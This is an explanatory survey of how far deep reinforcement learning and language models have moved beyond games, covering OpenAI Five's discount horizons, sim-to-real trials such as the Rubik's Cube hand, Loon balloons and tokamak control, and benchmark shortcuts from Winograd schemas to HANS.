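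Restoring a saved state removes much of the long-horizon problem, because the system doesn't have to repeat the steps that led there before it explores further. Restoring states works only in a simulator, though Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that returns to them by playing. Even the general version drew on some knowledge of the setting. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) call its way of grouping similar screens highly specific to Atari.

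DeepMind's Agent57 did not use saved states. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) trained one system to follow 32 policies, or rules for choosing actions. The policies differed in their reward for novelty and in their discount factors, which ranged from 0.99 to 0.9999, and a controller learned which policy to use. Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning system to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the Atari suite, though Ecoffet and colleagues objected that DeepMind had tested it under easier, mostly deterministic conditions.

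The last game on which Agent57 passed the benchmark was *Skiing*, where the reward arrives only at the end and depends on gates the player may have missed much earlier. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames per second. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues attribute this to the high discount factor, which made the total reward vary more and so required more data, much as the variance argument predicts. Yet a redesigned version by Kapturowski and colleagues passed the benchmark on all 57 games within 390 million frames, about 75 days of play. The number of frames needed fell most on *Skiing*, by a factor of 721. Most of the frames Agent57 needed on that game were therefore due to its algorithm and not to the long horizon itself.

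Exploration is still an open problem. *TopoExplore* (2026) compares a new method with Go-Explore on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Both methods receive the room, position and keys from the game's memory.

### OpenAI Five

*Montezuma's Revenge* combines a long horizon with rewards that are hard to find, and a system that never finds a reward can't learn from one, however short the horizon. Dota 2 tests the horizon more directly, since its games are long but have frequent signs of progress. Two teams of five heroes defend bases in opposite corners of a map, see only what is near their own side's units and buildings, and win by destroying a structure in the enemy base. A game lasts about 45 minutes at 30 frames per second. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so it took about 20,000 steps per game, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go.

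*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI built it. A copy of the same network, with about 159 million parameters, controlled each hero. At each step, each copy received some 16,000 numbers and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions. The network started from random parameters and learned by self-play, with 80% of games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. It was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that OpenAI had published in 2017. PPO limits how far each update can change the system's behaviour, so that one noisy batch of games doesn't undo earlier learning.

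In a comment on the June 2018 announcement, the pseudonymous writer gwern called the design "incredibly simple" and listed what it lacked, including tree search, a model of the environment, hierarchical learning and imitation of people. Training, however, took ten months and about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, or about 6.7 × 10^22 operations. OpenAI reported that the system played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself in that time.

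OpenAI Five lost to professionals in August 2018 at The International, the game's main annual tournament. OpenAI then trained it with eight times as much computation, and the new version beat the August one in 99.9% of games. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. Later that month, OpenAI let the public play against it for four days, and it won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%). Excluding 3,140 wins in games that people abandoned, it won 4,075 of 4,117 (99.0%).

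Irpan's reaction to the 2018 announcement supports OpenAI's account of what researchers had believed. Irpan, who by then worked at a rival, wrote that the long horizon had seemed "hard enough that I expected it to require something besides just PPO". He joked that everyone in the field eventually decides hierarchical reinforcement learning needs solving. After the announcement, he went from crediting AI progress about equally to hardware and software to a 60–40 split in favour of hardware.

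### How far ahead the training counted rewards

A 20,000-step game doesn't by itself show that a system learned over a long horizon, because the discount factor may have made distant rewards irrelevant. OpenAI used two easily confused measures of the discount horizon.

The first comes from adding up the discount weights. If a system received one unit of reward at every step forever, its discounted total would be 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the same as the undiscounted reward from 1/(1 − γ) steps. Multiplying that number of steps by *T*, the game time per step, gives the horizon *H* = *T*/(1 − γ). For OpenAI Five, *T* was 4/30 of a second, or about 0.133 seconds, so γ = 0.998 gives *H* = 0.133/0.002, or about 67 seconds.

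The second measure is the half-life, the delay that halves a reward's weight. It equals *T* × ln 2 / (−ln γ). At γ = 0.998 this is 0.133 × 346, or 46 seconds, the figure OpenAI gave in 2018. At γ = 0.9997 it is 308 seconds, which OpenAI rounded to five minutes. *H* at that γ is 7.4 minutes, and when γ is close to 1 the half-life is about 69% of *H*.

| Discount factor | Where OpenAI used it | *H* | Half-life | Weight of a reward 20,000 steps away |
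|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | Start of the June 2018 training run | 67 seconds | 46 seconds | 4 × 10^−18 |
| 0.9993 | Starting point of the horizon experiment | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | under 1 in a million |
| 0.9997 | End of the June 2018 training run | 7.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 0.25% |
| 0.99984 | Later training | 14 minutes | 9.7 minutes | 4% |

The last row uses the value in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019). The longest half-life in the original PPO paper was half a second, according to OpenAI. Gwern still found the 2018 horizons "absurdly short", which was a fair criticism for a 45-minute game, because at the first setting winning had almost no weight in judging an opening move.

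Berner and colleagues then took a skilled version of the system, trained with *H* at three minutes, and continued its training with several horizons, including three minutes as a baseline. Longer horizons gave higher win rates against the starting version, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains shrank towards the end. Twelve minutes is 5,400 steps. If the algorithm had been unable to link actions to rewards that many steps later, the extra weight on late rewards would have added only noise, and performance should have stayed level or fallen.

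This success is surprising because each update used stretches of only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play. The value function, a learned forecast of future reward, makes it possible. If destroying a tower tends to lead to a win, the forecast rises as soon as the tower falls. Situations that usually come just before a tower falls then get higher forecasts too, and over many updates the credit spreads to earlier points in the game. The system can then evaluate an action by whether the forecast rises in the next few seconds.

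This account doesn't require the network to form anything like a plan. A player who always moves towards situations with better forecasts may look far-sighted without representing a goal. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Jonathan Raiman, Susan Zhang and Filip Wolski examined this by training a separate model on the network's internal state. They report finding signs of sub-goals minutes before the heroes acted on them. If they are right, the network had learned some of the structure that hierarchical methods were supposed to supply, though a pattern that predicts a later action need not cause it.

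### Help from the designers

The most serious qualification to the result is that OpenAI rewarded the system for kills, gold and similar measures that people use to follow a game, rather than leaving it to learn for itself what leads to victory. Berner and colleagues call these extra signals important for successful training. Hierarchical reinforcement learning is meant to discover useful sub-goals. OpenAI's algorithm had no hierarchy, but it had less to discover because the engineers wrote a number of sub-goals into the reward.

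One experiment suggests that these rewards made training much easier but were not necessary. OpenAI trained its earlier one-against-one Dota bot using only wins and losses as the reward. Learning was about ten times slower and stalled for a while, but the bot still reached semi-professional level. It was weaker than the best bot trained with the fuller reward. The one-against-one game is also much simpler than the full game, so the result may not carry over.

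Written scripts also decided the order in which heroes bought items and acquired abilities, and which items they kept in reserve. These choices are among the slowest in Dota to bring a benefit. Berner and colleagues think the system would eventually have done better without the scripts, but they did not need to test this. For part of training, OpenAI also assigned heroes to random areas of the map and penalised them for straying, which pushed the system to try strategies it might not have found on its own.

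The match used 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI spent several weeks on pools of up to 25 heroes, where the system reached about the 95th percentile of players. It was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match. OpenAI had not yet established the cause but believed the problem was solvable. More heroes make the game more varied but not longer, so the small hero pool weakens the evidence that the system mastered Dota more than the evidence about long horizons.

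Quick reflexes are another possible explanation for the wins. The system received the state of the game as numbers, all at once, and reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the 250 typical of people. But in June 2018 the professional commentator William Lee, known as Blitz, judged it about average at landing the final blow on a unit, which depends on precise timing. He was more impressed by its strategy of repeatedly giving up its own safe part of the map to take the opponent's, a tactic he said had taken him eight years to learn.

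### StarCraft, Minecraft and Go

DeepMind's AlphaStar reached professional level at StarCraft II, another long game with hidden information, in the same period as OpenAI Five. Unlike OpenAI Five, it began by imitating replays of human games. Berner and colleagues note that statistics from those replays also guided decisions such as what to build and in what order, a part of the game comparable to the one that OpenAI scripted. AlphaStar then trained in a league, where some versions specialised in beating others. The two projects used related algorithms, so AlphaStar confirms that the approach works in a second game. The main qualification still applies, because neither system learned every long-range decision from scratch.

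Minecraft has no opponent and generates a new world for each game. To obtain a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, smelt the iron and make a better pickaxe, and each step depends on the one before. *Video PreTraining* (2022), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, described the first system to make diamond tools. They trained a network to imitate about 70,000 hours of online video, then improved it by reinforcement learning with rewards for items obtained along the way. The same reinforcement learning made almost no progress when it started from random parameters, which fits the argument that imitation can make feasible a search that otherwise would not be.

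A year later, DreamerV3, a system built by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, obtained diamonds without learning from human recordings. It learns a model of how the world responds to its actions and practises inside that model. The imagined sequences are only 15 steps long, and a value function again estimates the reward beyond them. DreamerV3 also received a reward at each milestone on the way to the diamond. The two systems weaken the suspicion that long-horizon learning needs an opponent of equal strength, but people still supplied the intermediate goals.

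A program can win almost all its games and still have a serious weakness, and the clearest example comes from Go. KataGo, a freely available program trained by self-play, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against a version playing at superhuman strength. The second program loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by leading it to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo misjudges as safe until it is too late to save them. A strong human amateur learned to beat KataGo in the same way without a computer's help.

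Self-play rarely produces such positions, so the program had little experience of them. OpenAI opened its system to the public partly to look for weaknesses of this kind. The system won 99.4% of its games, and 29 of the 3,193 teams that played beat it a total of 42 times. Four days of games against people is a much weaker test than an opponent trained to find weaknesses, and the system might do much worse against someone who had found the right trick.

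The claim that OpenAI had believed is still wrong, because PPO learned over thousands of steps in Dota 2 with more computation and no hierarchical method. Chollet's broader argument, with its example of the moon rocket, is stronger, since OpenAI Five needed 45,000 years of trial and error. OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 that needing so much experience can be impractical outside a game or simulation, but pointed to a robot hand that it had trained with the same software. Berner and colleagues expected the result to extend as far as contests between two sides that a laboratory can simulate hundreds of thousands of times in parallel.

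## Field trials outside games

A laboratory can run hundreds of thousands of copies of a video game in parallel, but it usually has only one of a given machine. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives nine reasons why methods that succeed in games may fail elsewhere. Several concern training. A game can be restarted freely, but a physical system has to perform acceptably even while it learns. Good simulators are rare, and some systems, such as the cooling plant of a data centre, are too complex to model properly. One decision may last from an hour to several months, and in drug treatment or online advertising the result may take months to appear. Engineers often have to start with an earlier controller's records, which cover only a small part of what could happen.

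A game also has a built-in score, whereas the operator of a physical system usually wants several things at once, such as reaching a target quickly and saving energy, and someone has to combine them into one number. Mistakes can damage the equipment or its surroundings, yet old records contain few dangerous mistakes to learn from. Conditions also change as motors wear and pipes clog in ways that no sensor detects. The other obstacles include delayed effects, very large sets of possible actions and operators who want explanations. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues later built a benchmark of simulated tasks to measure these difficulties.

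### From simulation to hardware

Most of the best-known trials avoided the cost of practice through sim-to-real transfer, which means training in a simulator and then running the result on physical equipment. The risk is that the network learns habits that work only in the simulator. Domain randomization, the most common remedy, makes the simulator vary:

1. Engineers build a simulator and adjust it to match measurements of the real equipment.
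2. They list the things it may still get wrong, such as friction, weight, delays and lighting, and give each a range of values.
3. Every training episode draws new values from those ranges, without revealing them to the network.
4. The network has to find behaviour that works across the ranges. If it has a memory, it can also work out the current conditions from how things respond and adjust.
5. Engineers run the trained network on the real equipment, often with no further training.

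In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) suggested that, with enough variety in training, reality may look like "just another variation". They trained a network only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 cm. The calibration in the first step still matters because it helps ensure that the randomized simulators cover the variation found in the real world, according to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021).

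While building a robot hand, OpenAI measured how much randomization helped a network that estimated the orientation of a Rubik's Cube from camera images. Without randomization, the network's average error was 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. With randomization, the error rose to 6.5° on simulated images but fell to 7.8° on real ones.

### The hand and the Rubik's Cube

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a network to control a five-fingered robot hand using PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five. The hand stood in a cage fitted with cameras and a motion-capture system. The network received rewards for moving closer to each sub-goal and for reaching it, and a penalty for dropping the cube. Each sub-goal was either a quarter turn of the top face or a flip that brought another face to the top.

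Choosing ranges by hand had taken OpenAI months in an earlier project, so the researchers automated it. Training began in one simulated environment matched to the real hand. The algorithm then repeatedly picked one quantity, set it to the edge of its current range and tested the network there. It widened the range if the network did well on average and narrowed it if the network did badly. Over several months the system accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

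The researchers gave each version ten physical trials. They started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as hard for the fingers as solving it but easier to set up. A full scramble took 43 sub-goals.

| Training | How the system read the face angles | Average sub-goals reached | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
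| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors inside the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, widest | Sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same network as the row above | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The 20% rate comes from two successes in ten attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The scramble also took 26 quarter turns to solve, as do only about three of the cube's 43 quintillion arrangements. If every sub-goal had the same chance of success, a 20% chance of completing all 43 would require about 96% reliability on each, and a 90% chance would require about 99.8%. The hand was therefore fairly good at individual movements but not reliable enough to complete dozens in a row.

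Critics, including Marcus, objected to the claim that the network had solved the cube. An ordinary program, the Kociemba solver, had worked out the moves, and the network only carried them out. Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that the key problem was sensing and control, "*not* finding the solution sequence". The trial is therefore weak evidence about long-range planning.

Tests in simulation suggest that the network adjusted to the cube it was holding rather than following a fixed routine. In 10,000 trials, its flips became faster as it handled a cube, with the time per flip falling by about 1.6 seconds, to roughly 4 seconds. When the researchers erased its memory partway through, it slowed down and then improved again. They could also tell from its internal state whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with over 80% accuracy. For the cube's weight, the accuracy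 was only 50–60%, little better than guessing. The researchers also tested the real hand with a rubber glove on, with fingers tied together, and while prodding it with a toy giraffe. It still managed several turns and flips, but they did not record success rates.

Another result shows that changes in physical conditions can make a trained network perform much worse. In OpenAI's earlier project, a network that rotated a plain block averaged 18.8 successes per trial, but only 4.0 when the researchers ran it again after changes to the hardware and simulation. A network trained with the widest automatically set ranges of simulated conditions averaged 32.0. The cube project left the toy world in that the hand had to deal with real friction, wear and slipping. But OpenAI also simplified the real-world conditions by putting sensors inside the cube, surrounding the hand with cameras and setting it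 a single known sequence.

### Balloons in the stratosphere

Loon, an Alphabet company, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. The balloons had no propellers and could only rise, sink or stay at the same height, so they could be steered only by moving them into winds blowing in a useful direction. The controller had to keep a balloon within 50 km of a point on the ground while saving enough battery power for the night.

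*Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller trained for this task in Loon's simulator. The training ran for tens of millions of simulated hours, on historical winds with random variations added. The variations mattered because a balloon measures the wind only where it is and relies on imperfect forecasts for other heights. In *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Candido (2020), Loon's chief technology officer, estimated that there were around 3^960 possible decision sequences, with three options at each of 960 decisions. Engineers also added a safety layer around the network.

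In July 2019, Loon flew one balloon with the learned controller over Peru and a second nearby with StationSeeker, the program its engineers had refined for years. The learned controller stayed closer to the target throughout. Loon then ran a larger test over the Pacific, with nearly 3,000 flight hours over 39 days, at a location where StationSeeker was known to do very well. The learned controller kept its balloons in range more often and used less power. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the learned controller's average time in range was about 55%. Time in range is limited because sometimes no available wind blows the right way.

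*The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) shows StationSeeker heading straight for the centre and drifting out the other side, while the learned controller stays near the edge and remains in range longer. It also reports that learned controllers can discover how to descend in the afternoon to store energy for the night. These examples are better evidence of looking ahead than flight time alone, because the controller gives up an immediate advantage for a later one.

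In a comment in *Nature*, the atmospheric physicist Osprey (2020) called the work a big advance but doubted that it would succeed as well everywhere. The experiment took place over the equator, where winds change direction with height in a way that helps balloons stay in position, and unusual disturbances during the flights probably helped further. Bellemare and colleagues deployed the controller at several locations around the world, but their long controlled comparison was over the Pacific.

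Of the four trials described here, this one came closest to leaving the toy world. Nobody could control the weather or restart a flight after a bad decision, and Loon moved the controller into normal operations. The flight over Peru took place a month before Marcus's *Wired* essay, although Loon published the results only in December 2020. The task was still much simpler than the improvised repair on Apollo 13, because the goal was a distance in kilometres and the controller had only three options. Loon closed in 2021, and Greaves and Castro turned the problem back into a simulated benchmark for other researchers.

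### Plasma in a tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas. The plasma can become unstable within milliseconds. Conventional controllers usually work, but experts must put a lot of effort into redesigning them for each new plasma shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained networks at DeepMind to control all 19 magnetic coils of the TCV tokamak in Switzerland.

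The researchers wrote a reward for the plasma shape, position and current they wanted, and a network learned to produce them in a simulator. Training typically took one to three days on 5,000 parallel simulations. During training, the researchers varied the plasma's pressure, resistance and current profile over ranges taken from earlier experiments. They also penalised the network for entering conditions that the simulator modelled badly.

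Each physical experiment began with a conventional controller forming the plasma. The network then took over, with no further training on the machine. In the basic test, its average error was 0.62 kiloamperes for the current and 0.75 cm for the boundary, well inside the researchers' targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm. Other networks produced several more complex shapes, including two separate plasmas that remained stable throughout the 200-millisecond test. Degrave and colleagues say that existing methods could probably have done this too, but only with a lot of effort. They report successful demonstrations and one repeat under the same settings, but no success rate over many attempts.

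The controller made 10,000 decisions per second, with a discount factor of 0.99 for each 0.1-millisecond step. By the formula used for OpenAI Five, that gives a discount horizon of 0.0001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.01 seconds. The network was trained to react quickly and accurately, and rewards half a second away had practically no weight. The experiment is strong evidence that a network trained in simulation can control a delicate physical machine, but it provides little evidence about planning far ahead. Unlike the Rubik's Cube project, it needed no special objects, because a tokamak is already a controlled environment with a good simulator and precise sensors.

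### Racing against champions

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues raced a drone called Swift against three champion pilots. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates. Swift used only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer. Training in simulation rewarded it for approaching the next gate and keeping it in view.

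Besides random variation, the researchers used a small amount of data from physical flights to correct the simulator. They flew the drone around the real track, recorded its exact position with motion-capture cameras, and measured how its movements and its own position estimates differed from the simulation. They then added models of those errors to the simulator and continued the network's trial-and-error training there.

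The human pilots had a week to practise. Swift then won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, or 15 of 25 in total. An evenly matched racer would win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five, so the results are stronger evidence that Swift was at champion level than that it was better than the human champions. Swift did, however, record the fastest race, by half a second.

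Some of the conditions favoured Swift. It reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it could measure its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground cannot feel. But the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as fast as Swift's. Swift did not take its opponent into account, and four of its ten losses came from collisions with the other drone. The pilots could recover from a crash if the drone still worked, but Swift's training had not covered this. Swift could also fail if a change in lighting altered the appearance of the track.

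The drone, the air and the opponents were real, but Swift had already practised on the track and flown it for calibration. A race also has clear rules and a finish line, so this trial was closer to a game played in the physical world than to a task outside games.

In all four projects, the network learned by trial and error in a simulator, where restarts were easy, mistakes were harmless and engineers had defined the score. The field trials therefore show that deep reinforcement learning can work outside a simulation. They don't show that it can learn without a simulator, and most of the obstacles that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues listed apply where no good simulator exists.

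### Robots that take instructions

A household robot would have to do many tasks in rooms it had never seen, and nobody can build a calibrated simulator of every home. Companies such as the start-up Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind, with its Gemini Robotics models, have therefore turned to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. Engineers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it on recordings of robots doing tasks, often controlled by a person.

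This approach replaces much of the trial and error with imitation, so it brings back the problem of compounding error. A fair test of the toy-world claim has to use homes that were absent from training. In 2025 Physical Intelligence tested its own model, π0.5, in kitchens and bedrooms of this kind. Tidying an unfamiliar room is evidence of generalisation, but the robots had simple grippers, so the tests don't settle whether a robot can learn fine work with fingers.

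Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT and a co-founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, predicted in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that humanoid robots would not become dexterous despite the hundreds of millions of dollars, and perhaps many billions, being spent on training them. *Pioneering roboticist Rodney Brooks says humanoid robots matching human skills is 'pure fantasy'* (Edwards, 2025) summarises his claim as saying that current approaches will not reach human-level dexterity on useful timelines. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Brooks calls the all-purpose humanoid assistants that Elon Musk envisions "pure fantasy thinking", partly because robots are poor at coordination.

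This claim is about practical scale, not a limit in principle. Brooks expects many humanoid robots within fifteen years, but says they won't look like today's models or like people. He would be wrong if a humanoid of the present kind learned to handle a wide range of objects as well as a person does.

The OpenAI hand gives some support to both sides. People rely on touch when they handle things, and videos of people at work don't capture it. OpenAI's network received the positions of the fingertips and the cube but no touch readings, and it dropped the cube or got stuck in most full-length trials. Someone who disagrees with Brooks could reply that it still achieved most individual turns and flips without touch, and that wider randomization and longer training raised the average number of sub-goals it achieved from 1.8 to 26.8 on the same hand. But it needed 13,000 simulated years of training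 for one rigid object. A home contains thousands of objects, many of which bend or fold, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give such objects as an example of something too complex to simulate properly.

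## Language tests and collections of failures

Researchers have mostly tested language understanding with sets of questions, rather than with tasks that also require action, such as having a robot tidy a room on request. Several times since 2011 they have proposed a test that seemed impossible to pass without understanding. Deep learning systems passed some of these tests within a year or two, and people then disagreed about what the tests had measured.

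### Winograd schemas

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, proposed an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only one or two words, but the change gives a pronoun a different meaning:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

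"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The contestant sees one of the two sentences, picked at random, and has to say what is too big or too small. A program that always chooses the noun nearest the pronoun gets "small" right and "big" wrong, so over many schemas it scores 50%, the same as guessing. Any other rule that relies only on the words the two sentences share also scores 50%.

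The word that changes could still give away the answer by association, so Levesque and colleagues excluded pairs where it does, such as a sentence about women and pills that ends in "pregnant" or "carcinogenic". They argued that the alternatives in the remaining pairs are words like "given" and "received", which occur in such similar contexts that even a huge collection of text would probably not help. They called the test "Google-proof". To do better than chance, a program would need some knowledge of the situation, for instance that an object doesn't fit in a container smaller than itself.

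For several years they seemed to be right. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best of six programs in a 2016 contest answered 58% of a set of similar pronoun questions correctly. In May 2019, a language model with extra training on such questions reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences. By November another had reached 90.1%. People score around 95%.

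Two of the test's three inventors co-wrote the paper, as did Marcus and Vid Kocijan, who built the 72.5% system as a graduate student. They conclude that the test was easy for people and easy to mark, but was not an adequate test of common sense, partly because it contained flaws. Other researchers had found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by simple association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" needs to be repaired, and the word "repaired" goes with roofs much more often than with trees.

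This flaw explains little of the final score. A program that got those 37 sentences right and guessed the rest would average about 57%, so the best system must have answered at least 88% of the other sentences correctly. Yanai Elazar and colleagues found a more serious problem. When they corrected for lax scoring, leftover patterns and knowledge leaking from the training data, existing models' scores dropped significantly. Kocijan and colleagues note that this analysis covered models trained specifically on such questions and not the newer ones that had only learned to predict text.

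They blame themselves for assuming that because people need common sense to interpret pronouns, machines would too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis about this in February 2011, eight years before models beat the test. He predicted that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. The test's weaknesses make a high score poor evidence of common sense, but they don't show that the models had none.

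### GLUE and SuperGLUE

A test with one type of question encourages specialised solutions, so other researchers combined several types. GLUE, released in 2018, averages the scores on nine tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, a network that Google built the same year, learned from a large amount of text by filling in missing words. After further training on each task, it scored 80.2. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, compared with 87.1 for people without special expertise.

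*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) replaced GLUE with eight harder tasks, including a version of the Winograd schemas. People initially scored nearly 20 points higher than a system built on BERT. Wang and colleagues expected significant progress to require substantive innovations in several core areas of machine learning, such as learning from fewer examples.

People kept their lead for about a year and a half. On 29 December 2020 Microsoft's DeBERTa, a network with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 89.9 against 89.8 for people. *DeBERTa* (2020) attributes the final improvement to making the model larger, though its designers had also changed the attention mechanism. The approach was much closer to scaling an existing method than to the innovations Wang and colleagues had expected.

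The win was narrower than the average alone shows. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) gives scores by task for a later version of DeBERTa, which did better than people on three tasks and worse on five. Its biggest lead, 76 to 67, came on a reading task where each question can have several correct answers. Without that task, people would have averaged 93.1 and DeBERTa 92.3. On the Winograd task, people scored 100 and DeBERTa 95.9.

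### Looking for shortcuts

A system can also score well by using a shortcut, a surface pattern that gives the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, became suspicious when BERT's best run scored 77% on a test of reasoning about arguments, close to the 80% average for untrained people.

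Each question gives a claim, a reason and two assumptions that might link them. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. Answering seems to require some knowledge of search engines and monopolies, which nobody had given BERT.

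Niven and Kao found that only one of the two assumptions contained "not" in 64% of the questions, and that choosing it gave the right answer in 61% of those. They then deleted the claim and the reason, leaving only the two assumptions, and BERT still scored 71%. Restoring either the claim or the reason added a few points, and the two gains together made up the difference between 71% and BERT's score on the full questions.

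Finally, they removed the cue by adding a copy of each question with the claim reversed. In the Google example, the claim became that Google is a harmful monopoly, which made the other assumption correct. Any word that pointed to the right answer in the original pointed to the wrong one in the copy. BERT's best score fell from 77% to 53%, and its average was 50%, no better than guessing.

They concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That is a fair description of a network trained on the test's 1,210 examples, but it doesn't show what the same network could have learned from better ones. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, addressed this question with a test called HANS. They suspected that networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another were mostly checking for shared words. "The actor paid the judge" follows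 from "The judge was paid by the actor", but not from "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words. In the standard training set, examples where this shortcut gave the right answer outnumbered those where it gave the wrong one by 2,158 to 261.

BERT got 84% on the standard test, but it and three other networks mostly scored below 10% on HANS sentences where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would give 50%. On HANS as a whole, online workers averaged 76% and linguists 97%, and the workers did about equally well whether or not the shortcut worked. McCoy and colleagues then retrained the networks with 30,000 extra examples built like those in HANS, about 8% more data, and most then did very well. BERT also improved on some kinds of sentence missing from the extra data, but scored zero on one other kind. Its failure therefore came largely from its training examples,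 not from a limit on what such a network can represent.

Later models do better, but unevenly. The table gives accuracy on the HANS sentences where each shortcut leads to the wrong answer. The BERT results come from *UNMASK* (2026), and the rest from *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). "Examples" are solved questions placed in the prompt.

| Model | Same words, different order | Run of adjacent words | Complete clause |
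|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard training | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 70B, three examples | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 100% | 73.5% | 80% |
| GPT-4, no examples, written reasoning | 100% | 61.3% | 94% |

GPT-4 averaged 84.5% on the misleading sentences when it answered without writing out its reasoning, which is better than the online workers and worse than the linguists, although the samples differed. Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, did far worse when given examples to follow. Yuan and colleagues also added an irrelevant truth, such as "and green is not red", to the sentences of an ordinary test, and GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 85.6% to 54.3%. The additions make the sentences strange, so some of that drop may come from confusion that people would share.

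Contamination, meaning that the test questions or their answers were in the training data, could in principle explain the improvement on HANS. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) searched the data used for two models they had trained and found almost no overlapping passages. They also found that larger versions of Llama 3.1 did better than smaller ones. On the standard sentence test, they checked 40 of the largest version's answers that were wrong according to the official key, and every one involved some ambiguity. For one, 31 of 100 human annotators chose the same answer as the model.

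GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about the limits of models in 2026. According to Madaan and colleagues, only GPT-3's developers, among the companies behind the major language models, had reported scores on any test of this kind in their release papers.

### Hand-picked failures

Critics have also published lists of questions that a model got wrong. In August 2020 Marcus and Ernest Davis described several of GPT-3's mistakes in *MIT Technology Review*. GPT-3 continued a story about a lawyer whose suit was stained by having him wear a bathing suit to court. In another story, a table was too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half and removing the top part. The fatal glass of cranberry and grape juice, which Marcus used again in his 2022 essay, also comes from this article.

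Davis put all 157 prompts online, with about as many successes as failures. He explained that they had tried candidate prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those it answered sensibly. This was a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but the resulting failure rate doesn't measure how often GPT-3 failed on ordinary questions. The examples did establish that GPT-3 could write fluently and still miss something any adult would notice, so nobody could rely on it for advice about the physical world.

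In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried some of the published prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and got sensible answers to several. He took this as a sign that such mistakes would keep disappearing as models became larger and better trained. But by then the prompts had been on the web for almost two years, along with explanations of the correct answers. The newer version's training data could have included them, or its developer could have fixed those particular cases.

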